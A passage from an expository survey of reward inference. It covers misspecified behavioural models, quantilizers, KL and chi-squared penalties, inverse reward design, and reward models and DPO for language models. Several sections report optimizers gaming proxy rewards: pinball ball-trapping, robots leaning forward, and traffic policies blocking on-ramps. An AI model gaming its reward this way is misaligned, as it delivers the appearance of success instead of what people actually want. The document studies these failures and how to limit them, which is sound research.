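Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also begin with a worst case but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They write the reward as a function of parameters $\theta$, such as the cost per minute, and measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure the error in the behavioral model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the real policy and the assumed one.

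The worst case applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person whose policy is almost identical to the model's in every state and for every reward. The recorded actions are also that person's most likely actions. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of its largest possible value.

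The construction changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the log. Because a log contains finitely many steering angles, very narrow peaks at those angles barely change the policy overall. But they greatly change how likely the log is under each reward, and the analyst's calculation depends entirely on that likelihood. Hong and colleagues consider such peaks unlikely in practice, since a real person would not favor exactly the angles that someone later recorded and avoid the angles right next to them.

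They then rule out such peaks by assuming *strong log-concavity*. This condition requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downward by at least a fixed amount $c$ as the reward parameters change. Roughly, once an increase in a parameter has made an action less attractive, a further increase cannot make it attractive again. If both the real and assumed policies satisfy this, then

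$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{real policy} \,\|\, \text{assumed policy})\big].$$

The expectation on the right is over the states the person visits, with both policies evaluated at the true reward. A better behavioral model reduces the divergence, and the bound on the squared error falls in proportion. Halving the divergence therefore lowers the limit on the error itself by only about 29%.

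Suppose the driver believes that the highway takes 11 minutes when it takes 10. The driver then chooses the highway over the 14-minute back road on 82% of trips instead of 88%, and an analyst who assumes correct beliefs infers a cost of 0.375 per minute instead of 0.5. If we treat the fork as the only state and know in advance that the cost is between 0 and 1, then $c$ is about 0.28 and the divergence is 0.017. The actual error is 0.125, and the bound guarantees only that it is at most 0.34, which is loose but still rules out a large mistake.

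The theorem provides no guarantee for the driver who has never noticed the shortcut. That driver would make the same choices whether they would love the side road or hate it, so the logarithm of their policy is flat in that parameter. The theorem requires people's choices to depend on the preference in question, though the dependence can be somewhat distorted.

Hong and colleagues report that, in gridworlds and the game Lunar Lander, small errors in the behavioral model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward, either under several simulated biases or with demonstrations from real people. They also give a simple navigation problem in which the log-concavity condition fails.

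Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave this condition mostly unexamined and assume a unique reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to measuring error by the distance between rewards, because two rewards can be close together and still rank every policy in opposite order. For example, the parameters of the drivers who like and dislike each minute by 0.01 differ by only 0.02, so confusing them is a tiny error under Hong and colleagues' measure but the largest possible error under Skalse and Abate's.

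Hong and colleagues don't use a third measure, the performance of a machine that optimizes the inferred reward in a new environment. They explain that some environments amplify small errors, so performance can't be bounded without knowing something about where the machine will operate. Their favorable result therefore bounds the error in the inferred reward but does not guarantee that the reward will transfer.

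### A missing term in the reward

An analyst can also be right about how people choose but wrong about what they could want. econirl's *Abstract MDP 4* (2026) simulates this case with 24 states and 3 actions. The simulated people follow the logit rule exactly, and their reward is a weighted sum of two features (weights 1.0 and −0.8) and the product of the two (weight 2.5). Most of the structural estimators and IRL methods receive the two features but can only fit a weighted sum of them, so they cannot represent the product, which has the largest weight.

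The author trains each method on data from 300 simulated people over 50 periods, repeats the exercise three times, and tests the same kinds of change as in the bus study. Some methods re-solve the decision problem after a change, while others keep their old policy.

| Method | Re-solves after a change | Policy distance | Regret, no change | New payoff | New dynamics | Penalized action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
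| Rust's full-solution method | Yes | 0.105 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Two-step method | Yes | 0.105 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | Yes | 0.105 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| GLADIUS | Yes | 0.038 | 1.16 | 1.15 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Behavioral cloning | No | 0.018 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 70.9 |
| f-IRL | No | 0.020 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 71.1 |
| Adversarial IRL | No | 0.022 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 71.4 |

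The choice probabilities from the three methods with an additive reward are off by about ten percentage points, compared with about two for cloning. Even when the environment doesn't change, the policies computed from their rewards lose almost 1 unit of value, while the clone loses 0.02. In the earlier bus study, where the analyst had the right features, the same three methods lost less than 0.001.

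GLADIUS predicts choices fairly accurately because its neural network can represent the product. The benchmark then summarizes GLADIUS's reward using only the two original features and re-solves the problem with that summary. This discards the product again, so GLADIUS has the highest regret in the table before any change.

econirl warns against comparing the last three columns between methods that re-solve the problem and methods that don't. A fixed policy can't adapt, and even the true old policy would lose about 71 once the penalty applied. The clone's 70.9 is therefore the cost of not adapting, and is no sign of a poor estimate. f-IRL and adversarial IRL did learn rewards, but the benchmark can re-solve only rewards that add up the given features, so it did not test whether theirs would transfer.

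The changes did not increase the losses of the methods that re-solved the problem. For Rust's method, regret was 0.97 before any change and 0.90 under the new dynamics. So these particular changes, unlike the new district in the driver's case, did not lead the optimizer into situations where the missing term mattered more. The author also made the missing term unusually strong to make its effect visible, and notes that a weaker one would cause smaller losses.

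An analyst could have detected this problem by comparing the structural model's choice probabilities with those of a flexible clone, because the clone fits the same log much better. This comparison is an easy test for a missing term, but it would not have revealed the driver's false belief, because the model with the inferred dislike fits the log as well as a clone does.

### What it takes to correct the behavioral model

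One response to these problems is to learn people's biases from data. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 using demonstrations from several similar tasks, and concluded that it was difficult without prior knowledge. Using several tasks requires assuming that the bias stays the same across them. Even then, a consistent bias looks much like a consistent preference. If the driver ignores small roads in five towns, the driver may be unaware of them or dislike them in all five.

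Another response is to put a known bias into the behavioral model. Researchers have built versions of IRL for people who discount hyperbolically and for people who are averse to risk. In a 2021 study, Chan, Critch and Dragan tested many models from behavioral psychology. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors in the reward and that making the model more accurate reduces those errors. Hong and colleagues report that the same study also found that an irrational person's choices can reveal more about the reward than an optimal expert's would, if the analyst knows what kind of irrationality the person has.

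Noise in a driver's choices can help an analyst infer the driver's preferences. A perfectly rational driver always takes the highway, whether each minute of travel lowers utility by 0.1 or 1, so the analyst can't use the choices to tell which is true. A driver who follows the logit rule with $\sigma = 1$ takes it on 60% of trips in the first case and 98% in the second. But an analyst who assumes the wrong kind of irrationality loses this advantage and may infer the preferences less accurately than if the driver had been rational.

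The analyst may also need to know how strong the bias is. Suppose an analyst realizes that the driver doesn't always consider the side road, but has to guess how often they do:

| Share of trips on which the driver is assumed to consider the side road | Inferred dislike | In minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.9 | 17.8 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 16.4 |
| 1% | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 0.11% (the truth) | 0 | 0 |

A better guess always reduces the error, but knowing only that the driver sometimes overlooks the road reduces it only slightly. With the third guess, the machine would still drive eight minutes out of its way to avoid a small road.

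The most direct remedy is to estimate what people believe separately from what they want, which is possible when the analyst already knows the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server wants only to win the game, so the reward is 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With the reward fixed, they could use each server's choices of serve direction to infer what that server believed about the chances of winning a point. They concluded that the servers' suboptimal play came from distorted beliefs, though they also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.

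An analyst could try something similar with the driver. If a delivery company paid the driver a large bonus for every minute saved, and the driver still didn't take the shortcut, ignorance would be a better explanation than dislike. The analyst could then use what the driver knows about the roads to interpret trips with no bonus. This assumes that the bonus outweighs anything else the driver cares about and that the driver knows the same roads on and off the job. Asking the driver which roads they know would be easier, but would require the analyst to trust the answer.

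Hong and colleagues cite work by Reddy and colleagues (2018) on people who misunderstand how a machine responds to their controls. The inferred reward was more accurate when the method explicitly learned what these people believed about the machine. Rawat and Rust mention another approach, from Hoiles and colleagues (2020), that treats attention as costly and infers that cost together with the reward. It assumes that people decide optimally what to find out, rather than that they already know everything relevant. This assumption may also fail, for example for a driver who has never suspected that a shortcut exists.

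Rawat and Rust note that there is still little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether they choose badly because they can't find the best option or because they hold false beliefs. The analyst's correction should depend on the cause. If the driver doesn't know about the side road, the analyst should remove it from the options in the logit rule. If the driver knows every road but can't work out which route is fastest, the analyst should keep the side road among the options and model how the driver plans.

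## Keeping the optimized policy close to the demonstrated one

An engineer who doubts an inferred reward can compromise between copying the driver and fully optimizing the reward. Several methods let a machine improve on the driver's recorded behavior while limiting how far it can depart from that behavior. The limit protects against errors in the reward, but it can also stop the machine from adapting when the dynamics change.

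### A penalty for leaving old habits

The simplest method subtracts a penalty for departing from a *reference policy* $\pi_0$, usually a clone of the demonstrator. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two policies, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$. In each state the machine maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}.$$

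As with the entropy bonus, setting the derivative to zero gives the best policy. Here $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ equals $\log \pi_0(a \mid s) + Q(s,a)/\lambda$ plus a constant, so

$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\exp\{Q(s,a)/\lambda\}.$$

When $\lambda$ is very large, the exponential is close to 1 for every action, so the policy nearly matches the clone. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the policy picks the best action among those the reference policy ever takes. The driver's logit rule is the special case in which the reference policy gives every action the same probability.

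At the fork, the log-odds of taking the highway are the reference log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by $\lambda$. The driver's old habits make the reference log-odds 2. After the roadworks, the true reward of the highway is 1 lower than that of the back road, so with $\lambda = 1$ the log-odds are $2 - 1 = 1$ and the car takes the highway on 73% of trips. If the reference chose both roads equally often, the car would take the highway on 27% of trips. The average trip takes 15.5 minutes, barely better than the clone's 15.8, even though the car has the true reward and information about the roadworks.

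This happens because the penalty in effect adds $\lambda \log \pi_0$ to the reward. With $\lambda = 1$, the added term is the log-policy reward, which favors the highway as strongly when it takes 16 minutes as when it took 10.

A weaker penalty lets the car adapt but protects less against a false reward. The table compares the fork with the city where the analyst overrated the route through the freight yard, assuming that the reference policy matches the driver's true habits in both places.

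| $\lambda$ | Highway trips after the roadworks (true reward) | Trips through the freight yard (false reward) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.03% |
| 0.25 | 12% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 100% |

Both figures should be close to zero, but no single $\lambda$ gets both below 10%. The penalty also rules out any action the reference policy never takes. If that policy gives crossing a newly built bridge a probability of zero, the car never crosses it, whatever the reward and however small $\lambda$ is.

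An engineer can choose another reference for the new environment. In their sepsis experiment, Hao and colleagues used one that gives all eight treatment combinations the same probability. The new policy is then free to depart from the expert's old habits, even where the inferred reward is doubtful. Their guarantee instead assumes that the records from the new environment cover the situations the best policy reaches, and it weakens as that coverage or $\lambda$ decreases.

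### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, published in 2016, limits the departure from old behavior differently. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of a machine that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks actions by their stated or inferred reward, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a share $q$ of the reference policy's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their probability under that policy. With $q = 1$ it is the clone, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes an optimizer restricted to actions that the reference policy takes.

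Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the property behind Taylor's guarantee. A quantilizer takes no action more than $1/q$ times as often as the reference policy does. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is the harm from an action that the reward fails to count, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(a)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c(a)].$$

So if the driver's habits cause uncounted harm averaging 0.01 per trip, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ causes at most 0.1 per trip on average. In the city, it enters the freight yard at most ten times as often as the driver, or on fewer than one trip in 100,000. This limit holds however much the analyst overrates the yard, whereas a large enough error outweighs the KL penalty.

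The same quantilizer also handles the roadworks perfectly. The driver took the back road on 12% of the old trips, so the best tenth are all back-road trips and the car takes that road every time. This works only if the better option was fairly common in the old trips. If the driver had taken the back road on only 1% of them, the car would take it on 10%. The car would never use the new bridge, because none of the old trips crossed it.

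The guarantee depends on the reference policy causing little uncounted harm on average. An engineer may have good reason to believe this about the old roads, but after a change the bound depends on the harm that old habits would cause in the new environment. If the roadworks put workers next to the traffic, the driver's habit of taking the highway may be more dangerous than before, and the bound is then ten times that larger harm.

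The uncounted part of the reward must also have an upper limit. Otherwise, large uncounted benefits on some recorded trips might cancel out large uncounted harms on others, and the quantilizer might keep only the harmful trips. Carey proves that if the uncounted part has a lower limit but no upper limit, either imitation or full optimization offers a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If it has neither limit, only imitation offers any guarantee.

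When a task has many steps, the limit has to apply to the whole task. A car that quantilized every turn separately with $q = 0.1$ could make each of ten turns ten times as likely, and so reach a street ten billion times as often as the driver did. Carey therefore treats a complete policy as a single action. In his experiments, the quantilizer ranks whole demonstrations by the stated reward and clones the best ones.

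The experiments use three games with deliberately misleading rewards. In Mountain Car, the reward is the car's distance to the right, although the aim is to finish quickly. In Hopper, a simulated robot is rewarded for leaning forward, although it should move forward and stay up. In Video Pinball, the reward is the score, although the player should not use a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers. Full optimization exploited the stated reward in all three games and earned less true reward than quantilizers did.

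Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. The one with $q = 0.01$ was substantially better in Hopper, but in the other two games the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the clone. Pinball was the only game for which the theory offered a guarantee. A small $q$ leaves few demonstrations to learn from. With $q = 0.1$, only 38 of the 380 recorded pinball games would remain. None of the tests changed the games' dynamics.

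### Penalizing where the machine goes

A small change in how a machine acts can greatly change where it ends up. For example, the driver reaches one street only by making ten turns in a row, each with a probability of 12%. A car that makes each turn half the time reaches that street about 1.7 million times as often, yet the KL penalty on its actions is only $0.43\lambda$ per turn.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead propose penalizing changes in $d_\pi(s,a)$, the share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair. They call a reward a *proxy* if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The proxy can come from data or from a designer. They define *reward hacking* as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

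Let $\rho$ be the correlation. Let $\hat g$ be a new policy's gain in average proxy reward over the reference policy, and $g$ its gain in average true reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

$$g \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\hat g - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{[d_\pi(s,a)-d_0(s,a)]^2}{d_0(s,a)},$$

where $d_0$ gives the reference policy's shares. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain has a variance of $1-\rho^2$. By moving its time around, a policy can gain at most the square root of that variance times $\chi^2$ from the unexplained part, and any gain beyond this has to be real.

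Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the new policy gains 0.9 on the proxy. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true gain is at least $(0.9-0.6)/0.8$, or about 0.38. If the same proxy gain requires moving further from the demonstrated policy, so that $\chi^2$ is 4, the bound falls to about −0.38 and does not guarantee any improvement.

The formula for $\chi^2$ divides by the reference policy's share of time in each situation, so $\chi^2$ is much more sensitive than KL divergence to situations that the reference policy rarely visited. Suppose a policy moves a tenth of its time to a situation that the reference policy visited on one step in 10,000. The KL divergence between the two sets of shares is about 0.6, and $\chi^2$ is about 100. If the reference policy visited that situation on one step in a million, KL divergence rises only to about 1.1, while $\chi^2$ rises to about 10,000.

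Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a broad family of penalties on actions, including the usual KL penalty, can't provide such a guarantee. For any penalty in the family, there is an environment where some policy scores better than the reference policy after the penalty but earns less true reward.

They tested both kinds of penalty in simulators where unrestricted optimization is known to go wrong. In the traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is the negative of total commuting time. A machine that maximizes average speed blocks the on-ramps, which keeps the highway clear but leaves cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and the glucose proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. In the gridworld, a robot that should water tomatoes earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants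 appear to be watered. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL penalty on state-action shares | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
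| $\chi^2$ penalty on state-action shares | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Penalties on actions prevented the disaster but improved little on the reference policy in the pandemic and glucose simulators. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took actions close to the reference policy's, but typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. The $\chi^2$ penalty on shares achieved more than 80% of the possible improvement in the traffic and glucose simulators, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulator. These figures are optimistic for every kind of penalty, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the strength that gave the most true reward, and an engineer with only a proxy couldn't measure true reward.

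The theory does suggest a strength, $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework and explains that the formula keeps the policy closer to the reference when the correlation is weaker. But the formula gives one number for the whole environment, so it can't let the policy move further from the reference at the fork while keeping it close around the freight yard.

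If the dynamics change, the engineer also has to decide which shares to stay close to. The old log gives the driver's shares on the old roads, which may be impossible to reproduce on the new ones. Running the clone on the new roads gives shares that are possible there, but they may not be worth staying close to. In Fu and colleagues' altered maze, the clone heads for a gap that is now a wall, and a penalty based on its new shares would encourage the machine to stay at the wall. A high correlation on the old roads also doesn't show that the correlation is high wherever the clone now goes. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound excludes every state-action pair that the reference policy never visits, so it gives no guarantee about driving over a new bridge.

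### Keeping several rewards in play

These methods optimize a single reward and limit the damage if it is wrong. A machine can instead keep track of all the rewards that fit the evidence and be cautious only where those rewards differ. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) apply this approach to rewards that a designer writes by hand. They treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as a definition of it, and assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in the environment they have in mind.

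Let $\hat w$ be the weights the designer wrote for a set of features, and let $\hat f$ be the average features of the behavior those weights produce in the training environment. The probability that the designer's true weights are $w$ is then

$$P(w \mid \hat w) \;\propto\; P(w)\,\frac{\exp(\kappa\, w\cdot \hat f)}{Z(w)}.$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior over $w$, $\kappa$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and $Z(w)$ corrects for how well other rewards the designer could have written would have done. Since $Z(w)$ is hard to compute, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use an approximation that runs maximum-entropy IRL as if the data were $\kappa$ demonstrations with features $\hat f$. An analyst with real demonstrations can keep a distribution over rewards in the same way.

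In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. The training map has no lava, so the lava feature is always zero and every weight on lava produces the same behavior there. The robot's belief about that weight therefore stays as broad as its prior, which leaves open whether lava is bad. The robot then samples plausible rewards and picks the path whose lowest reward among them is highest. When 5% of the test map is lava, this robot goes around it, while a robot that takes the written reward literally may drive through.

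In a harder version, the robot has no lava feature and sees each square only as 50 noisy numbers. The designer fits a linear reward to examples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot still avoided lava much more reliably than the literal one. Both did worse when the designer first trained a classifier for the three known terrains and based the reward on its output, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The test counted only how often the robots entered lava, so it doesn't show how much reward the cautious robot gave up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

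In worst-case planning, adding a constant to a reward doesn't change which path is best under that reward, but it can change which reward is the worst case. The planner therefore has to measure each path against a reference point. *Inverse Reward Design* compares several reference points, and the average features from the training environment worked best in its tests. This choice matters for transfer because it makes a robot that is unsure what to do try to reproduce its training behavior.

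In the roadworks example, the choice of reference point can decide the route even when the evidence is the same. The old trips fit any penalty per minute $m$ and taste for highways $t$ with $4m + t = 2$. Suppose the analyst knows only that $m$ is between 0 and 0.5. After the roadworks, switching from the highway to the back road changes the reward by $2m - t = 6m - 2$, which may be anything from −2 to +1. If the highway is the reference point, the worst case for switching is a loss of 2, so the car stays on the highway. If the back road is the reference point, the worst case for taking the highway is a loss of 1, so the car takes the back road.

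### Pessimism about thin data

With *pessimistic* methods, the machine lowers each inferred reward according to its uncertainty, for example by two standard errors, before optimizing. In the earlier example with 100 common and 100 rare options, the highest estimate was about 0.25 among the common options and 1.5 among the rare ones, with standard errors of 0.1 and 1. Subtracting two standard errors leaves 0.05 and −0.5, so the optimizer correctly picks a common option. Subtracting only one would leave 0.15 and 0.5, and the optimizer would still pick a rare option.

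Pessimistic offline IRL applies this idea when the machine has only a fixed log. It has to allow for uncertainty about both what each action is worth and where it leads. A single count of visits can measure both uncertainties while the roads are unchanged, but not after the dynamics change. The log contains 10,000 trips through the fork, so a pessimistic learner that relies on this count assigns little uncertainty to the highway's 10-minute travel time, even though that time is no longer correct.

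### Loosening the tie in the right places

An ideal method would detect that the dynamics had changed and depart from the demonstrated behavior only where the reward is well supported. A penalty, a quantile, or a distribution over rewards can't detect the change, because all three start from old behavior. Detecting it requires observations from the new environment. If highway trips used to vary by about a minute, a few trips of 16 minutes are strong evidence that something has changed. Hao and colleagues' set-up includes observations from the new environment.

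Once the car has information about the delay, it should switch to the back road if every plausible reward favors switching. At the fork, this requires every plausible value of $m$ to be above one third. Trips from the old roads alone can't establish that, but adding enough trips from a regime with a six-minute highway delay can. The car could then depart from the driver's old habit at the fork and still stay out of the freight yard, where the reward remains uncertain. This corresponds to a KL penalty with $\lambda$ set to 0.1 at the fork and 1 in the city, which brings both unwanted shares in the table close to zero.

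Among the methods above, only those that represent uncertainty about particular rewards can make this distinction. They also need that uncertainty to be accurate, and a wrong behavioral model can make it inaccurate. The driver who didn't know about the shortcut seemed to dislike small roads, and observing more trips only made the analyst more confident of this. A cautious machine would treat the mistaken inference as well supported and still take the ring road instead of the much faster direct route.

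The analyst could add the possibility that the driver didn't know the road. Under the dislike explanation, the direct route is 0.4 worse than the ring road, and under the ignorance explanation it is 8.5 better. A worst-case planner with the ring road as its reference point still takes the ring road, giving up a possible gain of 8.5 to avoid a possible loss of 0.4. A machine that maximized average reward would take the direct route if it assigned ignorance a probability above 4.5%, but the same rule would make it less careful about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect machines will need to use their uncertainty to ask the designer further questions. Here one question would be enough, since the two explanations differ on whether the driver has ever heard of the side road.

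## Reward models and imitation in language models

Language models are the largest current use of both cloning and reward learning. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, based on the text so far. In the terms used for the driver, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy.

Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of text and then adjust it to answer requests. One method, *supervised fine-tuning*, trains the model on prompts paired with written answers. It raises the log-probability of each token in those answers, so it is behavioral cloning. Another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), optimizes the language model against a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of answers.

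### A comparison as a discrete choice

A reward model is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a single score. Developers fit it with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp\{r(x,y_1)\}}{\exp\{r(x,y_1)\} + \exp\{r(x,y_2)\}}.$$

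This is the logit rule with two actions and $\sigma = 1$. If judges prefer the first answer 88% of the time, its reward is 2 higher than the second's, just as the highway's was for the driver. The analyst doesn't need a Bellman equation because the choice is static: nothing the judge does later depends on it.

Comparisons avoid one weakness of the driver's log because the judge sees both answers, so the analyst knows which options they considered. But the formula is still a behavioral model that can be wrong. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that when judges have different views, their combined preferences can be circular. Suppose one judge ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all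 three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, even if the analyst adds more of these judges in the same proportions.

### Why transfer to new dynamics is not the reason

In plain text generation, the next state is always the existing text plus the chosen token. Swamy and colleagues describe these dynamics as deterministic and known. They are also the same in training and in use, so the argument for inferring a reward to cope with new dynamics doesn't apply.

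Other parts of the structural argument still hold. New prompts are like the new destinations in the Google Maps study, because the same preferences may apply to them. Payoffs can also change. For example, an engineer who wants shorter answers can subtract a penalty for each word from the learned reward and optimize again, much as an economist adds a toll.

The argument about compounding errors is also weaker for language models. A self-driving car can learn to steer back onto the road, but a language model can only write a correction after a bad token, not delete it. Swamy and colleagues therefore doubt that learning to recover from mistakes explains the success of reinforcement learning, unless developers give the model some way to backtrack.

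### Direct preference optimization

If a reward model offers no advantage in transfer, it might make sense to skip it. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), introduced in 2023, fits the policy directly to the comparisons. RLHF usually includes a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, with the fine-tuned model as the reference policy $\pi_0$. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, we can rearrange the formula for the best policy under that penalty to get the reward:

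$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. This leaves the *implicit reward*, $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_0)$. DPO puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the formula fits the judges' choices, without training a separate reward model or using reinforcement learning.

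Suppose judges prefer one answer 88% of the time and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The implicit rewards must then differ by 2, so the log-ratios must differ by 20. Training therefore has to multiply the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's by about 485 million, starting from its value under the reference policy. If the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the other answer's probability stays the same, each token has to become only about 10.5% more likely on average.

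The implicit reward is the log-policy reward from the driver's case, measured against a reference policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that every policy is the best one for its own implicit reward under the KL penalty. If some explicit reward produced the policy, the implicit reward equals that reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt.

### When judging is easier than writing

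RLHF and direct fitting use the same comparisons, so neither a reward model nor the new answers it scores can add information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods lead to the same policy if the reward models and the policies can represent the same set of rewards and the optimization is exact.

In practice, training a reward model first often works better than training the policy directly on human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues reproduced this advantage with Pythia language models trained to summarize text. The offline version applied DPO to the human comparisons. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the current policy, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same comparisons, and applied DPO to the best and worst. The online version did better in GPT-4o evaluations, even though both versions used the same optimizer and settings.

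They then tested several possible explanations:

- Extra training steps could not account for the advantage, because it remained when both versions took the same number of steps.
- If additional samples made optimization easier, more prompts should have helped. Nearly tripling the training set for the online version barely changed the result.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data. But online training still helped when all the comparisons came from the output of a single policy.

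Another explanation is that reward models generalize better to new answers. Swamy and colleagues found that they do, but also that separately trained reward models were more accurate on held-out comparisons of the kind used in training. They therefore looked for an explanation for both results.

They propose that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. We can judge a route through a maze by checking that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, but to produce one we need to know which way to turn at every junction. If simple functions take less data to learn, a reward model can learn the rule for judging first, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Ng and Russell argued similarly for IRL in 2000, saying that a reward can be simpler than the policy it explains.

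This explanation predicts that the advantage will disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by asking for summaries of only two words, which left almost no sequence to plan. Online training then improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most. They also replaced the judges with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the answer in the same order. To score answers this way, a reward model must have learned the reference summary, and a model that has learned it could write it out. Online training brought no improvement here, although another round of offline training did, so the policy had not reached its limit.

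These are good tests because their results could have contradicted the explanation, but they aren't conclusive. Two-word summaries also leave fewer tokens over which errors can build up, so other explanations based on length would predict the same result. The explanation also implies that the advantage will vanish with enough comparisons. But it stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points at every dataset size the researchers tried, which they attribute to even the largest dataset being too small.

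If they are right, the reason reward learning helps language models has little to do with new dynamics. The econometrician's short list of features limits which rewards can fit the data, and a neural network's tendency to learn simple functions may limit them in a similar way.

### Implicit and separate reward models on new data

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, left open how well a DPO policy would generalize compared with learning from an explicit reward. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), Lin, Seto and colleagues compared the implicit and explicit rewards by how often each ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one. They used three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on one of three sets of comparisons and tested on held-out data from that set and on five other datasets.

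The separate reward model won 52% of its comparisons with the implicit reward on familiar data and more than 90% on new data. The implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most. This noticeably affected further training. After DPO, a small model had a win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on an instruction-following test. Two more rounds of DPO raised it to 13.9% when the separate model ranked the new answers, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward did.

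Swamy and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of implicit rewards to the difficulty of learning to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* using *Hamiltonian cycles*, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit reward identified correct routes in 99.3% of test cases, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, yet the same language model never produced a correct route. This result counts against Swamy and colleagues' explanation for the lower accuracy, but not against their claim that a policy can benefit from a separate reward.

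Razin and colleagues instead attribute the lower accuracy of implicit rewards to their reliance on specific words. A separate reward model scores an internal representation of the answer, which tends to reflect its meaning. An implicit reward adds up the log-ratios of individual tokens, so raising the reward of one phrase can lower that of another with the same meaning. They trained both kinds to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, then paraphrased the answers. The separate models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly. This is far below chance, so training had moved the paraphrases' rewards in the wrong direction.

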